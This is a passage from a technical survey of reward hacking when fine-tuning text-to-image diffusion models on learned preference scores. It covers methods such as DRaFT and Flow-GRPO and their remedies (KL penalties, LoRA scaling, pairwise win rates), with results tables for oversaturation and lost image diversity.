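It is also unclear why the gain did not transfer fully. HPSv2's annotators may have liked things that Pick-a-Pic's users did not, or the rest of the gain may come from flaws specific to HPSv2. Human ratings could have settled this, but Clark and colleagues relied on the scores and their own inspection of the images.

### Collapse, and ways to dial it back

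Training on the aesthetic score improved the images at first, but the generator eventually produced nearly the same high-scoring picture every time. Clark and colleagues also published unselected samples from generators they had overfitted to HPSv2 and PickScore, and described the images as less varied and less photographic.

Collapse can happen even when the optimiser works perfectly. If the only goal is a high average score, the ideal generator always produces the single highest-scoring image for each prompt. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* therefore argues that reward hacking, by which it means this loss of variety, is inevitable without some form of regularisation.

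Direct attempts to keep the images varied worked poorly. The DRaFT team randomly disabled parts of the aesthetic model during training, but the generator collapsed even when they disabled 95%. They also rewarded the generator for differences between images in a batch, which increased variety but lowered the aesthetic score and could make the images overly stylised.

LoRA offers a simpler remedy. Since all the training is in the added matrices, a developer can multiply them by a number α and use

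W + α · BA.

Setting α = 0 gives the base model, and α = 1 gives the fully trained one. Values in between give a smooth range of images, and the developer can choose a value without more training. The team used α = 0.75 for the generator trained on all three scores.

"Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards" compares LoRA scaling with early stopping and a KL penalty in an appendix on reward hacking, training on HPSv2 and using PickScore as the held-out evaluator. LoRA scaling worked best. However, the test was somewhat unfair to the KL penalty, which covered only the last denoising step, and PickScore is an imperfect measure for the reasons above. LoRA scaling is also more practical because each strength of the KL penalty requires a separate training run.

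### DiT-Air stops early

In *DiT-Air*, Chen, Qian and colleagues at Apple (2025) used HPSv2 in a similar way to finish training a much newer generator. They backpropagated the score through the sampling process, cutting the gradient off halfway through 50 steps. Because they trained all the generator's weights, they had no separate LoRA additions to scale down afterwards.

They trained on the 2,000 prompts with the lowest HPSv2 scores, hoping to fix the generator's weak points. This choice may have made hacking more likely, since the achievable score varies by prompt and a low score doesn't always mean a bad image. Each prompt also came up about 150 times over the 4,800 training steps of 64 images.

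HPSv2 sometimes gave very high scores to poor images, and the team stopped training early to limit the damage. They say the final generator had fewer structural artefacts and followed prompts better. Its score on GenEval, which tests for the right objects, counts, colours and positions, rose from 79.0 to 82.9 during this stage, and its PickScore rose from 21.5 to 22.1. The GenEval gain is more convincing because GenEval uses an object detector rather than a preference model like HPSv2.

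So stopping early can preserve real gains, but the paper gives no rule for when to stop. FID also worsened from 22.5 to 32.2, which could mean that the images became less varied, or only that they looked less like ordinary photographs.

### Does access to the gradient make hacking worse?

Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024) suggested in *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* that ReFL and DRaFT are more prone to reward hacking because they use the score's gradient directly. The team trained Stable Diffusion 2 on ImageReward with several methods and 1.5 million prompts, then asked people to compare the images for 400 prompts.

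| Method | Uses the gradient | ImageReward score | Rank among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | No | 0.845 | 1 |
| Weighting training images by score | No | 0.438 | 2 |
| DRaFT | Yes | 0.818 | 3 |
| ReFL | Yes | 1.290 | 4 |
| RAFT (retraining on the generator's own best images) | No | 0.338 | 5 |

ReFL had by far the highest score but ranked fourth in human preference, and its images contained too much detail and high-frequency noise. DRaFT and reinforcement learning had similar scores, but people preferred the images from reinforcement learning. This fits the hypothesis, but the reinforcement-learning run kept training on ordinary image–caption pairs to prevent over-optimisation, which DRaFT does not normally do. RAFT came last even though it does not use the gradient. DRaFT was only modestly faster here, taking 8.4 hours against 12.1 on the same hardware.

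A plausible mechanism is that preference models have weak spots like those exploited by adversarial attacks, which use a network's gradient to find tiny pixel changes that people barely notice but that greatly change the network's output. Clark and colleagues did something similar with DRaFT when they trained a generator to draw mice that an image classifier labelled as cats. The animals mostly kept their shape but acquired cat-like textures.

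Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, looked for such weak spots by measuring how far the score falls when pixel values change slightly in the worst direction. They call this drop sharpness. During a DRaFT run on HPSv2, sharpness correlated at −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward. These correlations are weak evidence of causation because many things change together during training.

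To address this, Kim and Sim compute the gradient after nudging both the image and the generator's weights in the direction that lowers the score, so that training favours score gains that persist under small changes. With DRaFT-LV on Stable Diffusion 1.5, this raised PickScore from 20.67 to 20.91 on HPSv2's benchmark. It also raised HPSv2.1 from 26.87 to 28.28, so part of the benefit may simply come from more effective training. They also had 17 annotators compare the images, but consider that study too small to be conclusive.

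In theory, black-box training offers only limited protection. *ReDiF* (Tighkhorshid, Dehghanian and Rabiee, 2025) points out that the two approaches estimate the same gradient on average if they sample images in the same random way. The black-box estimate varies more and never follows the pixel gradient of any single image. That should make a narrow weak spot in the score harder to exploit, but it would not remove a broad bias, such as a higher score for more saturated colour.

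Tighkhorshid and colleagues also compared the approaches with the same rewards and training budget. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, with a reward combining four image-similarity measures, reinforcement learning reached an FID of 26.4 and direct backpropagation reached 29.6 (lower is better). But the reward was similarity to a slower generator's images, not a preference score, and the direct version also sampled images differently and used a shortened gradient. Reinforcement learning, too, produced hacking artefacts when trained for longer.

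The most relevant comparison is in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (2025). Shen, Li and colleagues used HPSv2.1 to train the generator FLUX.1-dev with ReFL, DRaFT-LV and DanceGRPO, a black-box method. Annotators then rated images from 500 prompts.

| Generator | HPSv2.1 | GenEval | Rated excellent overall | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 28.9 | 67.8 | 5.3% | – |
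| ReFL | 29.8 | 65.6 | 3.1% | 16 |
| DRaFT-LV | 29.6 | 63.6 | 4.7% | 24 |
| DanceGRPO | 29.7 | 58.5 | 3.7% | 480 |

All three methods raised HPSv2.1 by similar amounts, and none increased the share of images rated excellent. DanceGRPO lost the most on GenEval despite having no access to the gradient, and it used 20 times as much computing time as DRaFT-LV. The small differences in human ratings could be due to chance, and the team wrote its own versions of ReFL and DRaFT-LV. Even so, the results are evidence against the idea that black-box training is safer at a given HPSv2.1 score.

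Other black-box runs show similar damage. *Step Back to Move Forward* (2026) reports that DanceGRPO produced exaggerated highlights and excessive contrast when trained on HPSv2.1, and dark tones with high-frequency textures when trained on PickScore. Hong and colleagues also found oversaturated images after reinforcement learning on HPS. Gradient access probably makes a score's narrow weak spots easier to exploit and causes reward hacking to start sooner, but reward hacking can happen without it.

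Researchers also disagree about the role of the denoising steps. Shen and colleagues blame gradient methods' focus on the last few steps, which mostly settle texture and colour. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) instead blames methods that send the same reward back through every step, although early and late steps do different work. Shen and colleagues built a gradient method that can also train the early steps. It adds known noise to an image, then uses that noise to recover a clean version. On its own, this method did not improve human ratings, and people rated 3.9% of its images excellent.

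Changing the reward made a much larger difference. The full method, SRPO, scores each image twice, once with desirable words such as "realistic" added to the prompt and once with undesirable ones, and uses the difference as the reward. Redder colours that raise both scores equally therefore no longer increase the reward. Annotators rated 29.4% of SRPO's images excellent, more than five times the share for the original FLUX, although realism was one of their criteria, which favoured SRPO because it trains for realism. SRPO also used the score's gradient throughout, yet its average HPSv2.1 score was 28.9, the same as the original generator's, so the score did not reflect the clear improvement that annotators saw.

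## Flow-GRPO on PickScore: a rising score and vanishing variety

A generator can also learn from a score without its gradient, by generating images and reinforcing the ones that score higher. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Flow-GRPO* with PickScore and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a flow model. PickScore rose sharply, and so did every other quality metric they checked. But without a KL penalty in training, different seeds ended up producing nearly the same image.

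Flow-GRPO adapts GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which DeepSeek introduced for language models in 2024. GRPO generates a group of samples for each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

### Denoising as a series of decisions

Flow-GRPO applies reinforcement learning by treating each denoising step as a choice. Given the prompt, the time step and the current noisy image, the generator selects the next, slightly cleaner image. The reward comes only at the end, when PickScore rates the finished image. DDPO, the 2023 method used as a baseline for DRaFT, already treated diffusion models this way.

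Flow models add a difficulty, because their usual sampler is deterministic. Once the seed has fixed the starting noise, there is only one possible next picture at every step, so the generator can't try alternatives. Flow-GRPO therefore adds fresh noise at each step. To keep the picture from becoming too noisy, it also removes a little more of the noise already there:

next x = x − Δ · [v + (σ²/2t) · n] + σ · √Δ · ε.

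Here x is the current picture, Δ is the step length, and v is the direction the network predicts. The time t runs from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (finished image). The network's estimate of the noise in x is n = x + (1 − t) · v. The fresh noise is ε, and σ sets its strength. With σ = 0 this is the ordinary sampler. With small enough steps, the correction keeps the distribution of pictures at every time t the same as in the ordinary sampler, so what the generator learns with the noisy sampler carries over.

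In a test on drawing text, very little noise slowed learning, while too much ruined the images and training failed.

Flow-GRPO also used only 10 denoising steps per training image, compared with 40 in normal use. This blurred fine details and shifted colours, but GRPO relies only on how the images in a group compare. Training became more than four times faster, with no loss in the final reward.

### Scoring a group of images

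For each prompt, the generator makes 24 images. Each image's advantage is

A = (its score − the group's mean score) / the group's standard deviation.

Suppose a group of four images has PickScores of 22.0, 22.4, 22.6 and 23.0. The mean is 22.5 and the standard deviation is 0.36, so the advantages are −1.39, −0.28, 0.28 and 1.39. Training makes the choices behind the last two images more likely and those behind the first two less likely. When a group's scores are close together, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the differences.

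Flow-GRPO gives every denoising step of an image the same advantage. Savani, Kveton and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* that this can reinforce an early mistake that later steps corrected.

GRPO compares images made from the same prompt, so it gets a usable average score the first time a prompt comes up. This solves a problem that DDPO had with large prompt sets. DDPO also tries to measure each score against the average for its prompt, but it builds up that average during training. When *PRDP* ran DDPO on HPSv2's roughly 100,000 prompts, each prompt came up only about five times in 1,000 rounds. DDPO then had to use the average over all prompts, and training became unstable. Switching off the per-prompt averages made DDPO unstable even with a set of just 45 prompts, which suggests that their absence caused the instability.

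### Two limits on the updates

After scoring a batch, GRPO may use the same images for several updates. By the later updates, the generator has changed, so the images no longer represent what it would draw. To limit this mismatch, GRPO computes the ratio ρ between a step's probability under the updated generator and its probability under the generator that made the images. It then maximises the average of

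min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A),

where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of the range, and ε is now a small constant. If A is positive, raising a step's probability brings no further benefit once ρ exceeds 1 + ε. If A is negative, lowering it brings no further benefit once ρ is below 1 − ε.

This ratio is a noisy measure of how far the generator has moved. *Flow-DPPO* (Ping, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that if an update moves a step by a KL divergence of k, the logarithm of ρ has a mean of −k and a standard deviation of √(2k). For k = 0.02, the mean is −0.02 and the standard deviation is 0.2, ten times as large, so whether clipping blocks an update depends heavily on chance.

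Clipping also has no memory of the base model. It limits how far the generator moves from its latest version, so many small updates can still add up to a large change. The KL penalty limits the total distance from the base model. At each step, the next picture follows a normal distribution, with the same spread for both generators but a different mean m, which gives a simple formula:

KL for one step = |m − m_base|² / (2σ²Δ).

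*PRDP* proves that the sum of the expected values over all steps is an upper bound on the KL between the finished images, so the penalty never underestimates how far the images have moved.

### What happened to PickScore

Liu and colleagues trained one generator on PickScore without the penalty and another with a penalty weight of 0.01. The first row of the table gives PickScore on test prompts, and the other rows give scores on DrawBench, a varied set of prompts. DeQA is a multimodal language model that rates visible distortions, and UnifiedReward is a newer preference model.

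| Metric | Before training | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore, test prompts | 21.72 | 23.41 | 23.31 |
| PickScore, DrawBench | 22.34 | 23.56 | 23.53 |
| Aesthetic score | 5.39 | 6.15 | 5.92 |
| DeQA | 4.07 | 4.16 | 4.22 |
| ImageReward | 0.87 | 1.24 | 1.28 |
| UnifiedReward | 3.33 | 3.57 | 3.66 |

Without the penalty, PickScore rose by 1.69 points on the test prompts. The reported scores appear to be cosines already multiplied by PickScore's scaling factor T. *PRDP* reports a PickScore of 0.2155 for Stable Diffusion 1.4, which looks like a bare cosine, and a T of 100 would turn it into 21.55. If they are scaled this way, the Bradley–Terry formula converts a 1.69-point lead into a predicted 84% preference for the trained generator's image.

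The same calculation gives 83% for the generator trained with the penalty, so the penalty barely reduced predicted preference. Both figures are PickScore's predictions for generators trained to raise PickScore, and the team checked them only with automatic metrics. The share of people who would prefer the new images could be lower.

Training on PickScore doesn't seem to have made images less faithful to their prompts, at least when the prompts are simple. Savani and colleagues used Flow-GRPO with PickScore on GenEval's prompts. The share of correct images rose from 63% to 68%, with most of the gain in counting and in giving each object the right colour. Without guidance, the share rose from 28% to 60%, so the training seems to have given the generator much of what guidance normally adds.

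### How much variety disappeared

Liu and colleagues say that without the penalty, the generator's outputs converged on a single style and different seeds produced nearly identical images. They show this with sample images and say that the penalty prevented it.

*Beyond the Dirac Delta* measured the loss of variety in similar runs on the same generator, using 40 images for each of 40 prompts. DreamSim diversity is the average squared distance between images generated from the same prompt, as measured by a network trained on people's judgements of similarity. CLIP diversity is the same average calculated from CLIP's image vectors.

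| Generator | DreamSim diversity | CLIP diversity | Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.647 | 0.213 | 72.7 |
| GRPO on PickScore | 0.376 | 0.097 | 36.2 |
| GRPO with a weak KL penalty | 0.401 | 0.109 | 39.1 |

By these measures, the generator lost between 42% and 54% of its variety. The loss is large, but smaller than the near-identical images in *Flow-GRPO* would suggest, perhaps because the runs differed in length and prompts. A test on 200 prompts gave similar results. The effect isn't specific to GRPO or PickScore. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, DDPO lowered DreamSim diversity from 0.748 to 0.397 with PickScore and to 0.427 with HPSv2.

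Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, describe the collapse as a competition between kinds of image, such as different poses or compositions. If w is the share of images of one kind, then

rate of change of w = w × (average score of that kind − average score of all images).

Suppose a generator draws a cat from the front half the time and from the side half the time, and the front views score 0.1 points higher. During training, the ratio of front views to side views grows exponentially, so even this small difference in score eventually eliminates the side views.

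Lost variety is also hard to recover. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* explains that training uses only the images the generator currently makes. Once the generator stops producing side views, there are none to reward, and the KL penalty gives no signal to bring them back.

### Why the other metrics missed it

Every metric in the PickScore table improved, including the four not used in training. Liu and colleagues suggest that quality held up without the penalty because PickScore overlaps with the evaluation metrics. That is plausible for ImageReward and UnifiedReward, which also predict human preferences, and for the aesthetic score, which, like PickScore, is built on CLIP. It is less convincing for DeQA, which measures distortions.

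A simpler reason the metrics missed the collapse is that they rate one image at a time. A generator that makes the same excellent picture from every seed gets the same average score as one that makes many different, equally excellent pictures. Even a perfect model of human preference would have this limitation if it rated images individually, so adding more preference models to the evaluation would not help. Comparing images from a few seeds side by side would reveal the collapse.

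*Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) distinguishes semantic collapse, in which images lose their recognisable content, from diversity collapse. It tests for semantic collapse with preference scores and for diversity collapse with distances between images.

#### Rewards for counting and spelling

The same metrics did catch the damage when Liu and colleagues trained on rewards that ignore how an image looks. One reward used an object detector to check GenEval prompts. For counting, it was

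reward = 1 − |objects drawn − objects requested| / objects requested,

so three giraffes instead of four earned 0.75. The other reward measured how closely the text in an image matched the text in the prompt, letter by letter. For these runs the team used a stronger penalty weight of 0.04.

| Training reward | Task accuracy | DeQA | ImageReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 63% objects, 59% text | 4.07 | 0.87 | 22.34 |
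| Objects, without penalty | 95% | 2.77 | 0.44 | 21.16 |
| Objects, with penalty | 95% | 4.01 | 1.03 | 22.37 |
| Text, without penalty | 93% | 3.66 | 0.58 | 21.79 |
| Text, with penalty | 92% | 4.06 | 0.95 | 22.44 |

Without the penalty, the generator learned to draw the right objects, but its images became visibly worse. PickScore fell by 1.18 points, so people should prefer the base model's image about 76% of the time. With the penalty, accuracy was the same and quality hardly changed.

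PickScore was useful here because it wasn't used in training and the damage was visible in individual images. But it might not have revealed the damage early on. When Ping and colleagues trained on GenEval2, a newer test of the same kind, PickScore and HPSv2 scores on unrelated prompts rose at first and fell only later.

#### PRDP's earlier test

In 2024, *PRDP* had already used PickScore and HPSv2 as held-out evaluators in its experiment with the aesthetic score. The experiment used 45 animal names as prompts and compared DDPO, an older method without a KL penalty, with the paper's own method at three penalty weights.

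PRDP (Proximal Reward Difference Prediction) compares two images, a and b, of the same prompt. Under the ideal solution for a penalty weight of β,

log(p_a / p_a,base) − log(p_b / p_b,base) = (score of a − score of b) / β,

where each p is the probability of the denoising path that produced the image. PRDP trains the generator to make the left side match the right. A larger β shrinks the target on the right, so the generator has less reason to move away from the base model.

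The table gives the results, with HPSv2 and PickScore multiplied by 100.

| Generator | Aesthetic score | HPSv2 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 5.49 | 28.36 | 21.55 |
| DDPO | 9.52 | 26.29 | 19.89 |
| PRDP, β = 0.1 | 9.70 | 26.47 | 20.38 |
| PRDP, β = 1 | 8.62 | 27.94 | 21.99 |
| PRDP, β = 10 | 7.45 | 28.41 | 22.12 |

DDPO reached a very high aesthetic score by generating similar pictures for every animal. PickScore and HPSv2 both fell because the pictures no longer matched their prompts. With the strongest penalty, neither score fell and the aesthetic score still rose by almost two points.

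In this experiment, the held-out scores could reveal the collapse because it removed the prompt's content from the images. Flow-GRPO's PickScore run lost variety, but its images still matched their prompts, so the scores didn't reveal the loss.

### Is the penalty just early stopping?

In Gao and colleagues' experiments with language models, a KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early. Liu and colleagues say this isn't true of their runs. Their training curves show the penalised generators learning more slowly but eventually reaching nearly the same reward, without losing image quality.

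A penalty and early stopping could have different effects because many changes to a generator would improve its counting equally well, and some of them would also ruin its textures. Without a penalty, nothing in training discourages the harmful changes. A penalty favours changes that improve counting while leaving the rest of the image alone. Stopping early makes every change smaller, including the useful ones.

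The results for object counting fit this explanation, since both generators reached 95% accuracy and only the unpenalised one lost quality. But the final figures alone can't confirm it. If the unpenalised generator reached 95% early and then kept getting worse, a version saved then might have been much better than the final one, so the fair comparison is between versions with the same reward.

*Beyond the Dirac Delta* comes close to such a comparison for variety. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the runs with and without the penalty ended at almost the same normalised PickScore, 0.741 and 0.735. The penalised generator was slightly more varied, so the penalty did more than limit the reward, but it restored only about 9% of the lost DreamSim diversity. The penalty weight was 0.001, a tenth of the weight in *Flow-GRPO*, which may explain why it helped so little. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the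 penalty increased variety but lowered the reward from 0.593 to 0.550, as early stopping would. The evidence that a penalty can beat early stopping is therefore stronger for image quality than for variety.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty requires longer training and that some prompts still led to reward hacking even with it. *DiverseGRPO* left the penalty out of its Flow-GRPO baseline because it slowed improvement too much for a practical comparison.

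### Protecting variety directly

The penalty may also be weakest in the early denoising steps, which matter most for variety. In one test, *DiverseGRPO* made images share their first few steps and then let them diverge. The first third of the steps accounted for about 66% of the change in variety, because early steps settle the composition while later ones refine details.

In Flow-GRPO, σ is largest in the early steps, and the KL formula divides by σ². With Flow-GRPO's choice of σ, the penalty for a given change in the network's predicted direction is proportional to (1 − t)/t. The penalty for the same change is therefore 81 times as large near the end, at t = 0.1, as near the start, at t = 0.9. As a result, it mostly limits changes to details and does little to limit changes to composition.

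*DiverseGRPO* removes the division by σ² and applies the penalty only to the first four of the ten training steps. It also gives a bonus to unusual images. The method sorts the images for a prompt into clusters by visual similarity, and each image receives a bonus proportional to

√(number of images in the group / number in its cluster).

In a group of 24 with 20 front views and 4 side views, this value is 1.10 for each front view and 2.45 for each side view. Compared with Flow-GRPO without a KL penalty, the method raised DreamSim diversity by 19% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 14% on FLUX.1-dev, with slightly higher PickScores. The paper doesn't report the base models' diversity in the same comparison, so it is unclear how much of the original variety remained.

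*Beyond the Dirac Delta* does allow that calculation for its own method, DRIFT. DRIFT adds a reward for each image's distance from the rest of its group, trains on clusters of similar images to exclude outliers, and adds noise to the prompt's representation. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, it reached a higher PickScore than plain GRPO and recovered 34% of the lost DreamSim diversity. But DRIFT trains on DreamSim distances, so that figure may overstate the recovery. It recovered only 23% of the lost diversity as measured by CLIP and 21% as measured by the Vendi Score, neither of which was used in training.

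## Two reinforcement-learning studies of HPSv2: oversaturated colour and lost prompt content

Flow-GRPO's generator lost much of its variety when trained on PickScore, but its images still matched their prompts. Training on HPSv2 has repeatedly damaged the images, giving them garish colours and leaving out parts of the prompt. Two teams have studied this closely. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, blame GRPO for magnifying small differences in score, while Hong and colleagues point to faults in the images that the scores fail to penalise.

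### Rising scores, garish images

Wang and colleagues trained the generator FLUX.1-dev with Flow-GRPO on 5,000 prompts written by a language model, making eight images per prompt. With HPSv2 as the reward, the score kept rising, but image quality collapsed at around step 160, with severe oversaturation. With UnifiedReward as the reward, the images deteriorated later, drifting towards an unnaturally dark style. Since the two rewards damaged the same generator's images in nearly opposite ways, the kind of damage probably depends on each reward's biases.

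The team tested the trained generators on several quality scores and on three benchmarks that measure how well images match the content of their prompts. UniGenBench, their own benchmark, has 600 prompts, each with one to five points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to check in the image. In a trial on 400 of these points, Gemini's answers matched the majority of five annotators 83% of the time.

| Measure | FLUX.1-dev | Trained on HPSv2 | Trained on HPSv2 and CLIP |
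|---|---|---|---|
| UniGenBench, overall | 61.3 | 58.8 | 61.8 |
| UniGenBench, requested style | 83.9 | 75.2 | 84.9 |
| GenEval, overall | 62.9 | 59.3 | 64.9 |
| GenEval, counting | 71.6 | 62.8 | 71.8 |
| T2I-CompBench, overall | 48.2 | 46.8 | 49.2 |
| PickScore | 22.42 | 22.62 | 22.61 |
| ImageReward | 1.27 | 1.34 | 1.30 |
| Aesthetic score | 6.13 | 6.20 | 6.25 |

When the generator was trained on HPSv2 alone, its scores fell on all three content benchmarks and rose on all three held-out quality measures (PickScore, ImageReward and the aesthetic score). A developer who checked only the quality measures would have thought the training was going well. The changes are modest for a generator whose images had collapsed, so the tested version may come from an earlier training step.

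The largest drop on UniGenBench was in following the requested style, which makes sense if the generator had started to give every picture the same vivid look. On T2I-CompBench, which tests combinations of objects and attributes, scores for shape and texture rose by about three points each, while those for counting and for placing objects side by side fell by about six. HPSv2 training seems to have improved how single objects look but made the generator worse at arranging several. This fits the way HPSv2's data was labelled, since annotators had to rank looks above prompt match.

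Some of the drop on GenEval could be a measurement problem, because GenEval's object detector may fail to recognise an object in a garish picture. The UniGenBench score also fell, and it doesn't depend on that detector.

### DanceGRPO: a weak generator improves and a strong one loses content

Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025) had already shown the problem with HPSv2.1 in *DanceGRPO*, using a similar method. They trained both FLUX.1-dev and the much weaker Stable Diffusion 1.4, generating 12 images per prompt. The table shows all their scores multiplied by 100.

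| Generator | HPSv2.1 | CLIP | PickScore | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 23.9 | 36.3 | 20.2 | 42.1 |
| Trained on HPSv2.1 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 21.7 | 52.1 |
| Trained on HPSv2.1 and CLIP | 33.5 | 39.5 | 21.5 | 52.2 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 30.4 | 40.5 | 22.4 | 65.9 |
| Trained on HPSv2.1 | 37.2 | 37.6 | 23.0 | 56.1 |
| Trained on HPSv2.1 and CLIP | 34.3 | 42.7 | 22.8 | 68.7 |

Training on HPSv2.1 alone raised Stable Diffusion 1.4's GenEval score by ten points and lowered FLUX's by almost ten. This is probably because Stable Diffusion 1.4 often fails to draw objects properly, so its better-looking images also tend to be more faithful to the prompt, whereas FLUX already draws most objects well and has less to gain from improving content and more from changing style. PickScore rose in both cases, so it did not show the drop in FLUX's GenEval score.

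Xue and colleagues describe the images from a generator trained on HPSv2.1 alone as unnatural and "oily". Clark and colleagues had seen a similar shift towards colourful, less photographic images with DRaFT. Xue and colleagues also show that different seeds gave similar images after training, so HPSv2.1 can cause diversity collapse too. They left out the KL penalty because it made little difference in their tests, but it mattered a good deal in *Flow-GRPO*.

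To fix this, they trained FLUX on CLIP score as well. They computed each image's advantage separately for the two scores and added the results, so that neither score could dominate just by having a wider scale. FLUX's GenEval score then rose instead of falling, and its HPSv2.1 score still rose by almost four points. Artists who compared images for 240 prompts preferred the ones FLUX made after training.

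Other teams have had less success with CLIP. In *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) reran DanceGRPO on HPSv2 and CLIP together, using HPSv2's public prompts instead of the original team's curated ones. FLUX's GenEval score fell from 66% to 54%, and the CLIP score hardly rose during training. FLUX's success rate at drawing a single requested object also fell, from 98% to 88%. In *Pref-GRPO*, the combined reward kept benchmark scores above those of the original FLUX, but the images still showed some reward hacking. Adding CLIP can help, but how much seems to depend on the prompts and settings.

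### How a tiny gap becomes a full-size reward

Wang and colleagues trace the collapse to the way GRPO calculates advantages, by subtracting the group's mean score and dividing by its standard deviation. Here are two groups of four images:

| Scores | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.280, 0.281, 0.282, 0.283 | 0.0011 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| 0.20, 0.24, 0.28, 0.32 | 0.045 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |

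The gaps in the second group are 40 times as wide, but the advantages are identical, so training reinforces the best image of each group equally strongly. Multiplying the scores by 100 and applying the Bradley–Terry formula gives only a 57% chance that people would prefer the best image in the first group to the worst. In the second group, even neighbouring images have scaled scores four points apart, which gives a 98% chance that people would prefer the higher-scoring one.

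If Δr is an image's score minus the group mean and σ is the group's standard deviation, the update for that group is proportional to Δr/σ. Halving σ therefore doubles the effect of each point of score difference on the update. Wang and colleagues call the result an "illusory advantage".

How much harm this does depends on how reliable the small gaps are. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each score as true quality plus random error, so that

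variance of the scores ≈ variance of true quality + variance of the error.

Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 0.1 points. If true quality within a group varies by 0.3 points, 90% of the variance in scores reflects quality. If it varies by only 0.05 points, the share is 20%. After the division, the advantages are equally large in both groups.

As with over-optimisation in general, the damage requires a consistent bias, not just random error. Suppose HPSv2 gives a small bonus for stronger colour. The bonus rarely changes the order of images in a group that differ a lot in quality, but it can decide which ranks highest when they are almost equally good. GRPO then reinforces the colour as strongly as it would a real improvement, and this repeats across prompts, always in the same direction.

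The problem may grow during training, since a generator that loses variety produces groups of similar images with similar scores. Both *DanceGRPO* and *Pref-GRPO* start every image in a group from the same noise, which probably makes the images more alike from the beginning. Xue and colleagues chose shared noise because different starting noise led to reward hacking and unstable training when they trained video generators.

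As evidence for their explanation, Wang and colleagues note that HPSv2's scores vary less within a group than UnifiedReward's, and that training on HPSv2 went wrong sooner. With only two reward models, that could be a coincidence. The size of the spread also means little by itself, since multiplying every HPSv2 score by 100 would make the spread 100 times as large and leave every advantage unchanged. The comparison doesn't measure the part that matters, which is how much of the spread reflects quality.

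### Rewarding win rates

Pref-GRPO, the method that gives the paper its name, replaces scores with comparisons. A judge model looks at every pair of images in the group and picks the better one, and each image's reward is its win rate:

win rate = comparisons won / (number of images − 1).

GRPO then turns these win rates into advantages in the usual way. The judge is UnifiedReward-Think, a vision-language model that compares two images directly. To separate the effects of the judge and the win rates, the team also trained a version that used UnifiedReward's ordinary scores only to decide which image won each pair.

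| Reward used to train FLUX.1-dev | UniGenBench | GenEval | PickScore | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3 | 62.9 | 22.42 | 6.13 |
| UnifiedReward's scores | 63.6 | 67.3 | 22.88 | 6.31 |
| Win rates from UnifiedReward's scores | 64.3 | 68.1 | 22.91 | 6.35 |
| Win rates from the pairwise judge | 69.5 | 70.5 | 23.02 | 6.52 |

Pref-GRPO has the best result in every column, and its sample images keep FLUX's original look. But most of the improvement seems to come from switching to the pairwise judge. On UniGenBench, switching from scores to win rates added 0.7 points, and the pairwise judge added another 5.1. On GenEval, the same two changes added 0.9 and 2.4 points.

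Switching to win rates removed much of the drift towards dark images that UnifiedReward's scores had caused. Wang and colleagues conclude that relative comparison is the main stabilising factor. They didn't run this test with HPSv2, so it is unknown whether win rates computed from HPSv2's scores would prevent oversaturation.

#### Does this remove the cause?

The arithmetic suggests it doesn't. If the judge ranks four images consistently, their win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same advantages as in the table of scores above. Every consistently ranked group of four gets these advantages, whether the images are nearly identical or far apart in quality. GRPO's division cancels any change in the overall spread, although Wang and colleagues argue that win rates help because they are more spread out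 than scores.

Win rates do limit the effect of outliers. Suppose four images score 0.280, 0.281, 0.282 and 0.300. Standard GRPO gives the last image an advantage of 1.73, while using win rates gives it 1.34. In a group of eight, the largest possible advantage falls from 2.65 to 1.53. An image that gets an unusually high score by exploiting a flaw therefore gains less, which may be why the dark style spread more slowly. This is a guess, since the team didn't test it.

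Training also keeps favouring some image over the others, even when all eight are excellent, because each comparison has one winner. If the judge has a consistent bias, training will keep reinforcing it. The average win rate is always one half, so developers can't follow progress on the reward curve and have to rely on held-out evaluators.

Randomly flipping 10% of the judge's decisions lowered Pref-GRPO's UniGenBench score only from 69.5 to 67.9. This doesn't show that the method would tolerate a judge that consistently prefers one kind of colour, because those errors wouldn't cancel out as random flips mostly do. Pref-GRPO's runs showed no visible collapse, so it may at least delay the damage for a long time, but a better judge and a cap on outliers would be enough to explain that.

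Pairwise judging also takes longer. With eight images, which make 28 pairs, computing rewards took 7 seconds per training step instead of 3. With 16 images, it took 22 seconds instead of 5. *GARDO* (2025) criticises the method for this added computation and for working only with preference-based rewards.

### Leaving out the division

Subtracting the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation tests the explanation more directly. In the worked example, the best image in the wide group then gets an advantage 40 times as large as that of the best image in the narrow group. *GARDO* reports that this change alone helps reduce reward hacking in image generators.

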